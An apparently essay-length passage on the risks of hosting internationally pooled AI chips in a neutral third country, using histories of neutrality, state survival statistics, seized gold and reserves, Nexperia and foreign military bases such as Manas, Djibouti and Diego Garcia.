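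The Austrian and Laotian settlements both had great-power support, and the Laotian one even had inspectors. Austria's lasted and Laos's did not mainly because outside powers had less to gain by cheating in Austria. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States needed Austria for a war it was already fighting, and each gained from keeping the other out. North Vietnam, however, needed Laotian roads every day for its war. Austria also had one government in control of the whole country, so foreign troops could not hide in territory that inspectors couldn't reach. A country hosting the chips could have the same control over its territory and still give outsiders a strong reason to cheat, as Laos did, because the chips would be immediately useful to any rival that took them.

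Finland made a different settlement with the Soviet Union, which had invaded it in 1939 and taken about a tenth of its territory by 1944. A 1948 treaty obliged Finland to resist any attack by Germany or its allies on the Soviet Union through Finnish territory, and recognized Finland's wish to stay outside great-power conflicts. The Soviet Union never occupied the country, and Finland remained a democracy with a market economy.

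Finnish leaders learned to anticipate Soviet objections. In 1958 Moscow disliked a new Finnish coalition government, so it suspended trade talks and left its ambassador's post empty. The government resigned within months. Moscow had done this without sending troops or breaking any rule of neutrality that Finland could have invoked. A great power that could bring down a host country's government this way could probably also influence who ran the country's data centers.

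### What has changed since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led Finland and Sweden, two of Europe's best-known non-aligned countries, to apply together for NATO membership that May. In Finnish polls, support for joining rose from less than 30 percent in January to above 70 percent by May. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Russia had attacked neither country, but its war in Ukraine changed their policy in about three months. A chip agreement might need its host to keep the same policy for decades.

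Ukraine changed its position even more often. According to Allison, it declared permanent neutrality as its aim in 1990, moved toward NATO in the 2000s, returned to "non-bloc" status in 2010 and gave up that status in December 2014. Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014, while Ukraine was still formally outside any bloc. Allison argues that a new promise of neutrality just before the 2022 invasion would probably have led to more Russian demands and delayed the attack somewhat, but not prevented it. Russian negotiators considered neutrality more seriously only after Ukraine had withstood the first assault.

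Switzerland has stayed out of alliances, but it no longer treats neutrality as a reason to avoid economic sanctions. In 2022 it adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia. It did so after a brief hesitation and under international pressure, according to Swissinfo's *Six takeaways from the rejection of the neutrality initiative*. Russia responded by refusing to let Switzerland represent Ukrainian interests in Moscow, saying it was no longer neutral. The Swiss government disagreed, but a go-between needs both sides to accept it. A country hosting the pooled chips would need the same acceptance.

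Opponents of the sanctions then tried to limit the government's power to impose them. Their initiative would have written "perpetual and armed" neutrality into the constitution. The Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* explains that it would have banned sanctions on countries at war, except for United Nations sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. It would also have banned cooperation with military alliances unless Switzerland was under attack or about to be. On 27 September 2026, 70.1 percent of voters rejected it, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports that every canton also rejected it. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said that Switzerland remained neutral and would keep deciding on sanctions case by case.

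This flexibility suits Switzerland, but it would be awkward in a country hosting pooled chips. If China went to war over Taiwan, for example, Switzerland could join Western sanctions and might come under pressure to cut off China's access to the chips on Swiss soil. The rejected rule would have made that harder, because it would have let Switzerland sanction a country at war only if the United Nations did, and the United States and China can each veto UN sanctions against themselves. A treaty on pooled chips could include a similar rule that covers only the data centers.

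Neutrality has not protected Switzerland from economic pressure by friendly countries, either. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 percent tariff on many Swiss goods, compared with 15 percent on most goods from the European Union. In November it agreed to lower the rate to 15 percent, while Swiss companies planned to invest $200 billion in the United States. The dispute was about trade, not neutrality, but it showed that the United States could quickly extract large commitments from a rich neutral country without threatening its territory.

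### What the statistics say about survival

The case histories could mislead, because people remember the dramatic ones. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal instead studied the survival of states statistically in *State Death in the International System* (2004). She defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. She focuses mainly on buffer states, which lie between two rivals. Each rival might prefer the buffer to stay independent, but neither can reliably promise to leave it alone, so each has a reason to take it before the other does. Norway and Iceland faced this problem in 1940.

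Fazal compared how long states survived, controlling for their power, their alliances and the change in world politics after 1945. Buffer states were significantly less likely to survive than other states. Power was only weakly related to survival. Conquest and occupation almost ceased after 1945.

The following figures come from Knowt's unsigned study notes on the article, *State Death in the International System*, so they deserve some caution. Of 202 states since 1816, 50 died, 35 of them violently. At any given time, a buffer state's risk of violent death was about 2.4 times that of other states. For deaths of all kinds, including peaceful mergers, the ratio was about 3.1. After 1945, the risk of violent death was about 6 percent of what it had been before.

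These figures allow a rough estimate for a modern buffer state. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, writes that one state disappeared every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, when the world had about a third as many states as now. That comes to about 0.5 percent of states a year, so the yearly risk for a buffer state today would be roughly

0.5% × 2.4 × 0.06 ≈ 0.07%

or about 2 percent over 30 years. The result is probably somewhat high for ordinary buffer states, because the 0.5 percent already includes buffers and peaceful deaths. It also assumes that conquest stays as rare as it has been since 1945. Fazal thinks that depends partly on whether other countries punish Russia for trying to conquer Ukraine.

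Other researchers have questioned whether location is the real cause. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicted state death, so rivals might be destroying buffer states because of old claims to their land. Lemke's *How States Die* (2025) covers a wider set of cases since 1810, including rebels and unrecognized governments that held territory. The chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) tests both explanations. It finds strong support for the view that being a buffer is dangerous, and none for the view that territorial disagreements are the underlying cause. Buffers also lost more of their wars. In a note on the book, Gleditsch points out that Lemke defines state death unusually broadly, including some cases where a rival force inside the country replaced the government.

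### Why these studies can't settle the question for chips

A chip host between the United States and China would not count as a buffer in Fazal's data because, according to the study notes, she excluded countries between rivals separated by an ocean. Her reasoning about buffers may still apply, because both rivals would fear losing the pooled chips to each other even if the host were far from both. Fazal examined a similar case, the American occupation of the Dominican Republic in 1916. She didn't class the country as a buffer, but American leaders worried that Germany would gain a foothold there.

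Selection bias is a more serious problem for any study of whether neutrality works. Countries with mountains, strong armies or little that others want can more easily stay neutral, so neutrality will look safer than it is. Great powers also impose neutrality on places they are already fighting over, such as Laos, which makes neutrality look more dangerous than it is. These two errors may not cancel out. Counting only the successes is an even worse error. About twenty European states were neutral when war began in September 1939, but apart from a few tiny ones, only Sweden, Switzerland, Spain, Portugal and Ireland stayed out until the end.

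Pooled chips would also give several countries a reason to invade a host such as Switzerland, which a government might choose because few countries had any reason to invade it before. No state in these studies held anything quite comparable, so the estimate of 2 percent is weak evidence about the risk to a host with much of the world's computing power.

### Surviving is different from refusing

Studies of state death also measure the wrong outcome for an AI agreement. Sweden in 1941 counts as a complete success in such data because it kept its independence and territory, even though a German division crossed it by train that year. Fazal notes that great powers since 1945 have often replaced governments without redrawing borders, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. A government installed this way could hand over every chip in the country without any change to its borders.

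The rivals need the host to refuse to serve either of them, and they need it to survive only because a conquered country can't refuse. The host's citizens would probably put survival first. Belgium refused to let German troops through in 1914 and suffered four years of occupation. Sweden's leaders had seen Germany invade Norway, and their decision to let German trains through was understandable and may have saved many Swedish lives. If an agreement relied on its host to choose as Belgium did, a small country would have to risk its people for the sake of a treaty between larger ones.

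Some concessions might be harmless. Switzerland could accept a worse trade deal, or Finland a different prime minister, without giving anyone control of a data center. But the neutral countries that escaped invasion in the Second World War often gave way on what made them valuable, which for Sweden was its ore and railways. Sweden could at least stop the trains when the danger had passed. A host that lent its chips to one rival for a few months could take back the hardware, but the rival would keep the AI system it had trained.

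## When small states were pressed to give up assets they held for others

A country hosting pooled chips would mostly be holding other people's property, so it would be more like a bank that stores foreign gold than like Sweden, which owned its iron ore and could decide whom to sell it to. Great powers and allies have pressed several custodians of foreign assets to give up what they held. The best-documented cases are two transfers of gold around the start of the Second World War, the Russian reserves frozen in Belgium since 2022, and the Dutch dispute over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia.

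These cases are a biased sample because little is written about custody that works. For example, Belgium sent two-thirds of its gold to Britain, the United States and Canada before the German invasion, and Germany got none of that gold. We can therefore learn more from these cases about how hand-overs happen than about how often they do.

### The Czechoslovak gold in 1939

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), in Basel, Switzerland, is a bank for central banks. Several European governments and Japan founded it in 1930 to handle German reparations payments. Protocols of 1930 and 1936 protected its deposits from seizure and other government interference, in both war and peace. An AI agreement might well give a neutral data center similar protection.

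In March 1939 the Czechoslovak central bank had about 55 tonnes of gold at the Bank of England in London, roughly half in its own name and the rest in an account belonging to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). German troops occupied Prague on 15 March. Three days later, the central bank issued two orders under German pressure, according to *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* (Michálek, 2017). It told the Bank of England to move the 26.7 tonnes held in the Czechoslovak bank's name to the BIS, and it told the BIS to move 23.1 tonnes to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank.

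The Bank of England ignored the order about the direct account because the British government had frozen Czechoslovak assets, but the BIS obeyed the other order. Michálek writes that the BIS doubted whether its customer was acting freely but instructed London anyway. According to the BIS's own history, however, the duress came out later. The Bank of England moved almost all the gold on 21 March, the day the request arrived, according to an internal Bank history. By the end of the month the gold had left the receiving account, and most of it had gone to the Belgian and Dutch central banks.

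Both parts of the gold had the same owner and were in the same city, and Germany used the same pressure to get them. Britain saved only the part it could freeze, and Germany got the rest, which an international institution was protecting.

The immunity failed because it protected deposits from seizure by governments, not from the properly signed order that an authorized customer had sent. It also hindered a rescue, since the finance minister, Sir John Simon, told Parliament in June that the protocols barred Britain from stopping the Bank of England when the BIS told it to move gold. According to Hansard (1939), the record of parliamentary debates, Harold Macmillan asked twice whether Britain could take the matter to the tribunal set up by the 1930 convention. Simon replied that as far as he knew there was no legal dispute to settle.

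Simon also told Parliament that the Bank of England did not know whose gold it was holding for the BIS. But according to the Bank's internal history, its staff were fairly sure that the gold came from a Czechoslovak account and believed it was going to a German one. The gold had been gone for about two months when Simon asked in late May whether the Bank still had it, and the Bank's governor, Montagu Norman, avoided the question.

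Norman had already turned down a French proposal for a joint protest to the president of the BIS, because he thought political pressure on the president would endanger the institution's future. The worry was reasonable, since a custodian that refuses orders for political reasons will soon lose its reputation for neutrality. But by turning the proposal down, Norman put the interests of the BIS ahead of those of one of its depositors.

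When Britain went to war with Germany in September 1939, the government told the Bank of England not to carry out any BIS order that seemed likely to benefit the enemy. Norman objected that this contradicted the accepted reading of the immunities, which the government's own lawyers had supported in June. The protocols had not changed since then, so the legal obstacle had evidently depended partly on how much the government wanted to overcome it.

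The Czechoslovak gold was gone three days after the order. The operators of a neutral data center could face a similar order if an army or a new regime took over an office with authority to instruct them. They would need grounds for refusing an order that looked valid, such as a waiting period or a rule that both rivals must confirm it. The MIRI draft has both safeguards for moving chips across borders, since it requires 14 days' notice and lets either the United States or China veto a move.

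Czechoslovakia waited much longer to get its gold back. It lost about 45 tonnes in all. The United States, Britain and France set up a commission in 1946 to share out the gold recovered from Germany, and Czechoslovakia soon received 6 tonnes. Michálek shows that the United States then held up the remainder of its share, mainly to get compensation for American property that Czechoslovakia had nationalized. The rest reached Prague in 1982.

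### The Belgian gold in 1940

In early 1940 Belgium's finance minister, Camille Gutt, entrusted the country's remaining gold, about 200 tonnes, to France, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Belgian gold in the hands of foreigners*. France was a much stronger custodian, with one of the largest armies in the world, and was about to become Belgium's ally.

When the German army broke through, the Bank of France sent the gold to the port of Lorient for shipment to the United States, as the Belgians wanted. The ship instead went to Dakar in French West Africa, docking on 28 June, six days after France signed an armistice with Germany (Plasschaert, 2011, *Nationale Bank van België (2)*). The French authorities later moved the gold inland, more than 3,000 kilometers from German-occupied France.

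Germany claimed the gold in the name of the Belgian central bank, whose head office in Brussels was now under German occupation. Germany had strong leverage over the new French government at Vichy because it occupied more than half of France, held over 1.5 million French prisoners of war and charged France heavily for the occupation. Pierre Laval, the Vichy minister who led the policy of collaboration, agreed to hand over the gold in October 1940, hoping for better treatment but with no firm promise of it.

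The delivery took about 18 months. Trains, river boats, trucks and camels carried the gold to Algiers, and planes took it on to Marseille. The last of it reached Berlin in 1942. French officials had many chances to change their minds, but the shipments continued even after Laval lost office in December 1940.

Vichy also had several hundred tonnes of France's own gold in West Africa, which it kept. Laval could offer the Belgian gold with little immediate loss to France because it belonged to somebody else. The leaders of a country hosting chips might feel the same temptation, since giving away a foreign company's hardware would hurt their own citizens less than almost any other concession. Keeping the chips far from an attacker helps little if the attacker can hurt the host somewhere else.

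Belgium had one useful remedy, a claim on the Bank of France's money in New York. In February 1941, the Belgian government in exile obtained a court order freezing $260 million of it, according to the news agency report *Belgian Claim*. After the liberation, the Bank of France repaid Belgium in full from its own gold and sought compensation from the Allied commission. The commission's preliminary award for the Belgian gold covered about 91 of the 200 tonnes. The owners of pooled chips could similarly ask the host to keep a large deposit in another country, which they could claim if the host gave up the chips. This would give the host a reason to resist, though a government fighting for its survival might forfeit the money.

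### Russia's reserves in Belgium

Euroclear, a company in Brussels, stores securities for banks and governments and settles trades in them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it held at Euroclear. The frozen bonds gradually matured into cash. According to *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026), in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ, Euroclear now holds about €200 billion of Russian funds, more than 80 percent of its balance sheet. The sum is nearly a third of Belgium's annual economic output.

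Russia still owns these reserves but cannot use them. Since 2024 the European Union (EU) has sent Ukraine most of the profit that Euroclear makes by investing the cash, reasoning that Russia has no right to it. *Belgium's 'Golden Goose' Is Keeping Billions From Ukraine* (Firestone, 2026) similarly distinguishes Russia's money from the cash that the sanctions have generated.

In autumn 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed going further. Euroclear would lend the cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Germany and most countries near Russia supported the plan.

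Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, refused to agree unless the other members met three conditions. They had to share all the legal and financial risk, guarantee immediate funds if Euroclear had to repay Russia, and get other countries that held Russian assets to take part. He feared that Russia would sue Belgium under a 1989 investment treaty and win more than the country could pay.

Russia and the United States also applied pressure. Russian officials threatened retaliation, and in December the Russian central bank sued Euroclear in a Moscow court for about $230 billion. European intelligence officials described a Russian campaign to intimidate Belgian politicians and Euroclear's managers. An American draft peace plan would have put $100 billion of the frozen assets into American-led efforts to rebuild Ukraine and given the United States half the profits.

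On 12 December the EU used an emergency provision to freeze the Russian assets indefinitely. Until then, all member states had to agree every six months to renew the freeze, so Hungary alone could have ended it. A week later, after a night of negotiation, EU leaders dropped the plan to lend out the cash. They agreed instead to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on the financial markets, and reserved the right to use the assets later.

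Belgium could not have vetoed the Commission's plan, which needed only a large majority of members to pass. Belgium prevailed mainly because the others didn't want to overrule the country that would face the lawsuits, or to give it an unlimited guarantee. It also helped that Italy and a few other members shared its doubts, and that the EU could get the money another way. Belgium's partners might have pushed harder if they had wanted something that only Euroclear had. A country that held much of the world's computing power could face that kind of pressure.

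The dispute continues a year later. The Moscow Times' *Euroclear Sues Russian Central Bank in Belgian Court* (2026) reports that the Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay more than $250 billion, and that Euroclear has sued in Belgium to block the ruling. Valérie Urbain, Euroclear's chief executive, said in November 2026 that no amount of capital would let the company survive a confiscation. She thinks its shareholders, including the Belgian state, would have to help first. Belgium still opposes using the assets, but *Hoe de bevroren Euroclear-tegoeden voor België zowel een zegen als een vloek zijn* (Coigniez, 2026) notes that income from them can pay for all of Belgium's aid to Ukraine. Belgium therefore has a financial interest in keeping the assets frozen, regardless of its legal worries.

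Some European officials may be considering moving frozen Russian assets from Euroclear to an international organization so that Belgium's objections would no longer matter. *Замороженные активы РФ могут передать из Euroclear международной организации* (Фенин and Сечкин, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, attributes this idea to one unnamed European source, so it may come to nothing. But it points to a weakness in any plan that relies on a reluctant host, because other governments may be able to move the asset to a more willing one.

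From Russia's perspective, Belgium has hardly been a safe custodian. Its refusal protected Russia's ownership, but Russia has been unable to use the money for more than four years. A host that froze one rival's share of the pooled chips would likewise deprive that rival of what it joined the agreement to get, even if the host never gave the chips to anyone. The owner would also lose more than Russia has, because Euroclear's cash keeps its face value and earns interest, whereas AI chips would be badly out of date after four years.

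### Nexperia

The Netherlands acted against Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, shortly after the United States had put pressure on the company. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers, and the Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2019.

In December 2024 the United States put Nexperia's owner, Wingtech, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. American officials told Dutch diplomats in June 2025 that Nexperia might be able to avoid similar restrictions, but that its Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, would almost certainly have to be replaced. On 29 September the United States extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed firm, which included Nexperia.

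The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a 1952 law that no minister had used before. His order let him block or reverse Nexperia's decisions for a year, including any decision to move assets abroad. At the request of the company's European managers, an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang on 1 October. Within a week it had also put all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator's control.

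The Dutch government said it had acted because of serious failures in how Zhang ran the company. It feared he was moving technology and production to China, which could leave Europe without essential chips in an emergency. The managers had also told the court that Zhang made Nexperia order far more silicon wafers than it needed from another company he controlled. Karremans denied that the United States had played any part in his decision.

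Wingtech and the Chinese government said that the Dutch were following American orders. The June conversation, in which Washington asked for the change of leadership that later took place, supports this claim, and so does the timing. The managers' complaints support the Dutch account, and in February 2026 the court found enough reason for concern to order a full investigation. Both explanations are probably partly true. The American rule would have hurt Nexperia badly if Zhang had stayed, which made an existing quarrel urgent. Which motive came first would matter little to a rival with chips in a third country, because it would lose control of them either way.

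China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The plant in Dongguan had handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers in several countries soon ran short of parts. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it.

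That didn't return the company to its owner, because the court's measures stayed in force. A minister can withdraw an order to calm a dispute, but the Dutch government could not tell the judges to change their ruling. Independent courts would make it harder for a host government to hand over chips as a political favor, but they could also prevent that government from returning chips as part of a deal.

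The two countries have in effect divided the company. Nexperia lost control of five Chinese subsidiaries in the last quarter of 2025 and recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). The Chinese operations have found other suppliers and started up the Dongguan plant again. In July 2026, as Wang (2026), in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, reports, China said the two governments had agreed to help the companies settle the dispute through talks. Instead, the lawsuits multiplied:

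- A court in Dongguan froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, as Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported in September.
- Nexperia sued Wingtech, its own former Chinese unit and Zhang for an estimated $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).
- In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or pay up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) quotes Wingtech's answer that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

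The officials the Dutch court appointed are now looking for investors to buy a stake in Nexperia. Wingtech accuses them of proposing to split off the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

Wingtech's ownership of its shares gave it little control over factories in Europe, and a Dutch court has had just as little control over those in China. Contracts for pooled chips would have the same weakness if the host came into conflict with an owner's government. China could hurt the Netherlands quickly because most of the finished chips came from a Chinese plant. A country hosting data centers would also depend on foreign suppliers, so each rival might be able to punish it for favoring the other. That threat could help keep a host impartial, but it could equally force a weak host to obey whichever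 rival could cut off supplies faster.

### Gold can be repaid, but an AI lead may be permanent

In all these disputes somebody lost control quickly, and courts and diplomats took much longer to put things right.

| Asset | Time until the owner lost control | Time until it was made good |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovak gold at the BIS | 3 days after the forced order | 43 years |
| Belgian gold in French Africa | 4 months after the armistice | About 4 years |
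| Russian reserves at Euroclear | Days after the invasion of Ukraine | Still frozen after more than 4 years |
| Wingtech's control of Nexperia | About a week | Still in court after 14 months |

The delay matters less for gold, because one bar can replace another. German officials melted down looted gold and recast it, so the Allied commission gave each country a share in proportion to its losses, without trying to find the original bars. In 1948 the BIS likewise returned 3.7 tonnes of looted Belgian and Dutch gold that it had received from Germany during the war.

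A captor would need much less time to benefit from stolen chips. On the MIRI draft's figures, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a one-gigawatt site with a million of them performs about 10^21. The time needed to reach the draft's ban on training runs above 10^24 operations would be

10^24 ÷ 10^21 = 1,000 seconds,

or about 17 minutes. A run a thousand times larger would take about 12 days. Real training is perhaps two or three times slower than this, and the captor would also need skilled engineers, data and chips without working locks. Even so, it could finish a very large run in less time than the seven weeks that the Dutch order lasted.

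The captor would keep the resulting AI system even if it returned the hardware, and money might not make up for that. Belgium could specify the size of the guarantee it wanted, although the other EU members would not promise unlimited payment. Nobody could say in advance how much a rival would lose by falling permanently behind in AI. Ordinary legal penalties would be far too small. The €300 million the Dutch court threatened is about 1 percent of the value of the hardware at a one-gigawatt site.

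The EU's treatment of the Russian profits would also be a dangerous precedent for chips. The EU took the income from the reserves and left Russia the reserves themselves, which may be a fair compromise with money. A host could similarly argue that it was only lending out idle chips and would return them all, but it would still be taking the computing that makes the chips valuable.

Chips have one advantage over gold, since a kill switch might let their owner disable them before a captor could use them. Belgium could do nothing about its crates of gold in West Africa except go to court in New York. But an owner with the only key could break the agreement by threatening to shut down everyone else's computing, so the rivals would have to decide who would hold the keys before any chips were shipped abroad.

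## How small states bargain over foreign military bases

Military bases provide more evidence about hosts than gold deposits do, because great powers have rented so many of them. *Base Politics*, by the political scientist Alexander Cooley, cites an official 2004 count of 860 American military installations overseas. Host governments have had decades to raise the rent, demand new terms or order foreign troops to leave. A country hosting pooled chips would have similar choices.

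### Domestic politics and base agreements

Cooley argues that the stability of a base agreement depends mainly on two features of the host's domestic politics: how much the rulers rely on the base for money, security or political support, and whether the country's institutions make its promises credible. An authoritarian ruler can sign an agreement quickly and may keep it as long as it is useful, but no court or parliament can stop the ruler from demanding more. Established democracies take longer to agree, but their later governments usually keep to what parliament ratified. Agreements are least stable when a country is becoming democratic, because new politicians can win support by attacking a deal that a dictator made.

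The Philippines fits this account. Ferdinand Marcos, its dictator until 1986, relied on American support and hosted large American bases. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate voted 12 to 11 against a new bases treaty, although the United States had offered about $203 million a year. American forces left in 1992.

### Manas, where Russia and the United States bid against each other

The United States opened an air base at Manas, Kyrgyzstan's main airport, in December 2001 to support its war in Afghanistan. Most accounts put the original rent at about $2 million a year, though StrategyPage's *Cold War Nostalgia Comes Alive* (2009) gives $5 million. Companies linked to President Askar Akayev's family received fuel contracts worth far more than the rent. After protesters overthrew Akayev in 2005, his successor, Kurmanbek Bakiyev, demanded about $200 million a year but settled for $17.4 million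 in 2006.

Russia disliked having an American base in a former Soviet republic. On 3 February 2009, after talks in Moscow with President Dmitry Medvedev, Bakiyev announced that he would close it. Russia had offered $2 billion in loans and $150 million in aid, and Duck of Minerva's *Manas* adds that Russia would also write off $180 million of debt. The package came to more than 130 times the yearly rent, although most of it was a loan. Kyrgyzstan's annual budget was about $1.1 billion, according to AsiaNews' *Kyrgyzstan to close US air base*. Russia also applied pressure. NATO StratCom COE, a research center linked to the alliance, describes threats to economic cooperation and a Russian media campaign that focused on accidents linked to the base and often exaggerated or invented its faults.

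The Kyrgyz parliament approved the closure of the Manas airbase within weeks, and the government gave the Americans 180 days to leave. In June President Bakiyev let them stay. The rent rose to $60 million a year, and the base was renamed a "transit center", which made the reversal easier to explain. The Congressional Research Service's *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* also lists more than $66 million for the airport and its air traffic control. The agreement came up for renewal every year.

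The lower American bid won partly because Bakiyev had already collected some of Russia's higher one. Russia had paid the $150 million and a first $300 million of the loan by the end of April. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Bakiyev's About-Face on Manas Angers Russia* reported surprise that he had secured both the Russian loan and the higher American rent. Russia ultimately withheld the other $1.7 billion of the loan. The American rent would continue only while the base stayed open. Anyone paying a country to host chips should therefore pay in installments, and a great power trying to bribe that country would probably learn to do the same.

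Bakiyev's success was brief. In April 2010 Russia put export duties on the fuel it sold to Kyrgyzstan, while Russian television attacked his family's corruption. Protesters, already angry about corruption and energy prices, overthrew him within days. The new leaders accused the United States of enriching his family through fuel contracts. Almazbek Atambayev, who became president in 2011, said he would not renew the base agreement when it ran out in 2014. In 2012 Russia agreed to write off almost $500 million of Kyrgyz debt and got a longer lease on its own base nearby. The United States was leaving Afghanistan and had less reason to compete, so it gave up Manas in June 2014 and moved the work to Romania.

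Over about 12 years, Kyrgyzstan raised the rent on the American base roughly thirtyfold and twice told the Americans to leave. Both presidents who profited from the base lost power in uprisings, and each successor reopened the terms, which broadly fits Cooley's account. If the rivals paid for a chip site through a ruling family's companies, the next government would have a popular reason to cancel the agreement.

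### Djibouti, with several tenants at once

Djibouti has rented bases to several countries rather than choosing one patron. It has about a million people and lies on the strait between the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden, on one of the world's busiest shipping routes. American forces have used Camp Lemonnier, a former French base, since the early 2000s. China opened its first overseas base about six miles away in 2017. French, Japanese, Italian and Spanish forces are there too (Brookings 2020).

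The United States reportedly paid more than $30 million a year for Camp Lemonnier in Djibouti before 2014, though the South China Morning Post's *US gets new 10-year lease on military base in Djibouti* puts the figure at $38 million. The 2014 lease raised this to about $63 million a year for ten years, with an automatic ten-year extension, according to Navy Week. The Congressional Research Service (2021) mentions rumors during the negotiations that China and Russia were considering bases of their own. China pays $20 million a year for ten years, with an option for ten more, according to a 2016 interview with Djibouti's foreign minister summarized in CCAS's *CHINA-PLA NAVY*. Chinese lenders also financed a railway to Ethiopia, a water pipeline and port facilities, so the rent understates what Djibouti gets from China.

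Competition between great powers has raised the price of foreign bases, as the political scientists Renanah Joyce and Brian Blankenship explained in a Cato Institute interview. In their research on Djibouti, they found that its leaders asked the United States for more as other countries showed interest. American efforts to keep rivals out strengthened Djibouti's position, and its leaders learned from the new offers what their land was worth. American money also had less influence once Chinese money was available.

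Having several patrons probably also protects Djibouti. An outside power that tried to overthrow its government would endanger the troops of several others, and Djibouti can lose one tenant without losing all its income from bases. That income is about $300 million a year, roughly a tenth of the economy, according to one estimate in *Foreign military bases in Djibouti*. Djibouti has not evicted the United States, China or France.

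Foreign companies have been less safe in Djibouti. In February 2018 the government seized a container terminal that DP World, a company owned by Dubai, had run under a 2006 concession. Arbitrators in London ruled that the concession was still valid, but Djibouti kept the terminal. A Chinese state company owned nearly a quarter of Djibouti's port operator, and American commanders worried that China might gain control of the terminal that supplied their base. The seizure was probably less risky for the government because it had many other partners, and anyone who punished it severely might push it closer to a competitor. The owners of pooled chips could have the same difficulty punishing a host country that seized the chips.

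Djibouti's arrangement would also be hard to copy for chips. Each great power there has its own fenced base and guards. If the United States and China each guarded their own chips, each would keep possession of them, which placing the chips in a third country is meant to prevent. They could instead guard each other's chips, but then each would be well placed to steal the other's.

### Diego Garcia, where a country outside the treaty has a veto

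Diego Garcia is the largest of the Chagos Islands, in the middle of the Indian Ocean. Britain separated the islands from Mauritius, then its colony, in 1965. It later removed as many as 2,000 inhabitants so that the United States could build a base. The United States originally paid a low and partly secret price, by taking up to $14 million off what Britain owed it for Polaris missiles. About 2,500 people, mostly Americans, now work at the base.

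The International Court of Justice and the United Nations urged Britain to return the Chagos Islands to Mauritius. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty recognizing Mauritian sovereignty over them. Britain would lease back Diego Garcia for at least 99 years at a minimum of £120 million ($159 million) a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain* (2026). Britain had sought American support first, and the Trump administration welcomed the agreement.

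In January 2026 Donald Trump called Britain's planned transfer of the Chagos Islands to Mauritius "an act of GREAT STUPIDITY". The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to disputes with Britain over Greenland and over the use of Diego Garcia for attacks on Iran. The bill needed to ratify the treaty ran out of time in the British Parliament in May. In September the defense secretary, Wes Streeting, said Britain couldn't proceed without American support. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) reports that the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed in November to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year. Because the treaty remains unratified, Britain still administers the islands and Mauritius has no lease income.

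The United States did not sign the treaty, but its objection was enough to stop the treaty. The Institute for Security Studies argues that Mauritius tied its sovereignty to the changing priorities of great powers when it offered the lease. A country hosting the chips could face the same problem if it paid for power plants and gave up other opportunities for an agreement that one of the rivals then abandoned.

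Britain initially denied the United States permission to use Diego Garcia for attacks on Iran, and later allowed only limited strikes on Iranian missile sites, which it described as defensive. Britain's legal authority mattered even though the Americans had aircraft, fuel and most of the staff on the island. A small country might find it harder to refuse, since Britain has nuclear weapons and decades of military cooperation that the United States wants to keep.

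The authority to refuse is also of limited use to a host that doesn't know what its tenants are doing. British ministers had assured Parliament that no American flights carrying secretly detained terrorism suspects had passed through Diego Garcia, but in 2008 the United States admitted that some had. The 2009 agreement on Manas did not let Kyrgyz officials inspect American cargo. A chip host would need its own information about how tenants used the machines, and the rivals might resist giving a third government that much access.

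### Greenland, where access was not enough

Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark with about 57,000 people. Under a 1951 defense agreement, Denmark let the United States operate bases there without paying rent. At its Cold War peak, the American presence included 17 installations and more than 10,000 personnel, according to *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky* (Barsoe and Jeppesen, 2026). Only Pituffik Space Base remains, with about 150 American military personnel.

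The United States reduced its presence in Greenland by choice. Rogelberg (2026) points out in *Trump already has open door to grow U.S. military presence in Greenland* that the 1951 agreement already allowed it to expand. But during 2025 and early 2026, Trump demanded ownership, and the White House said that using the military was an option. Fortune (2026) reports that he argued Russia or China would otherwise move in. Britain had given similar reasons for occupying Iceland in 1940.

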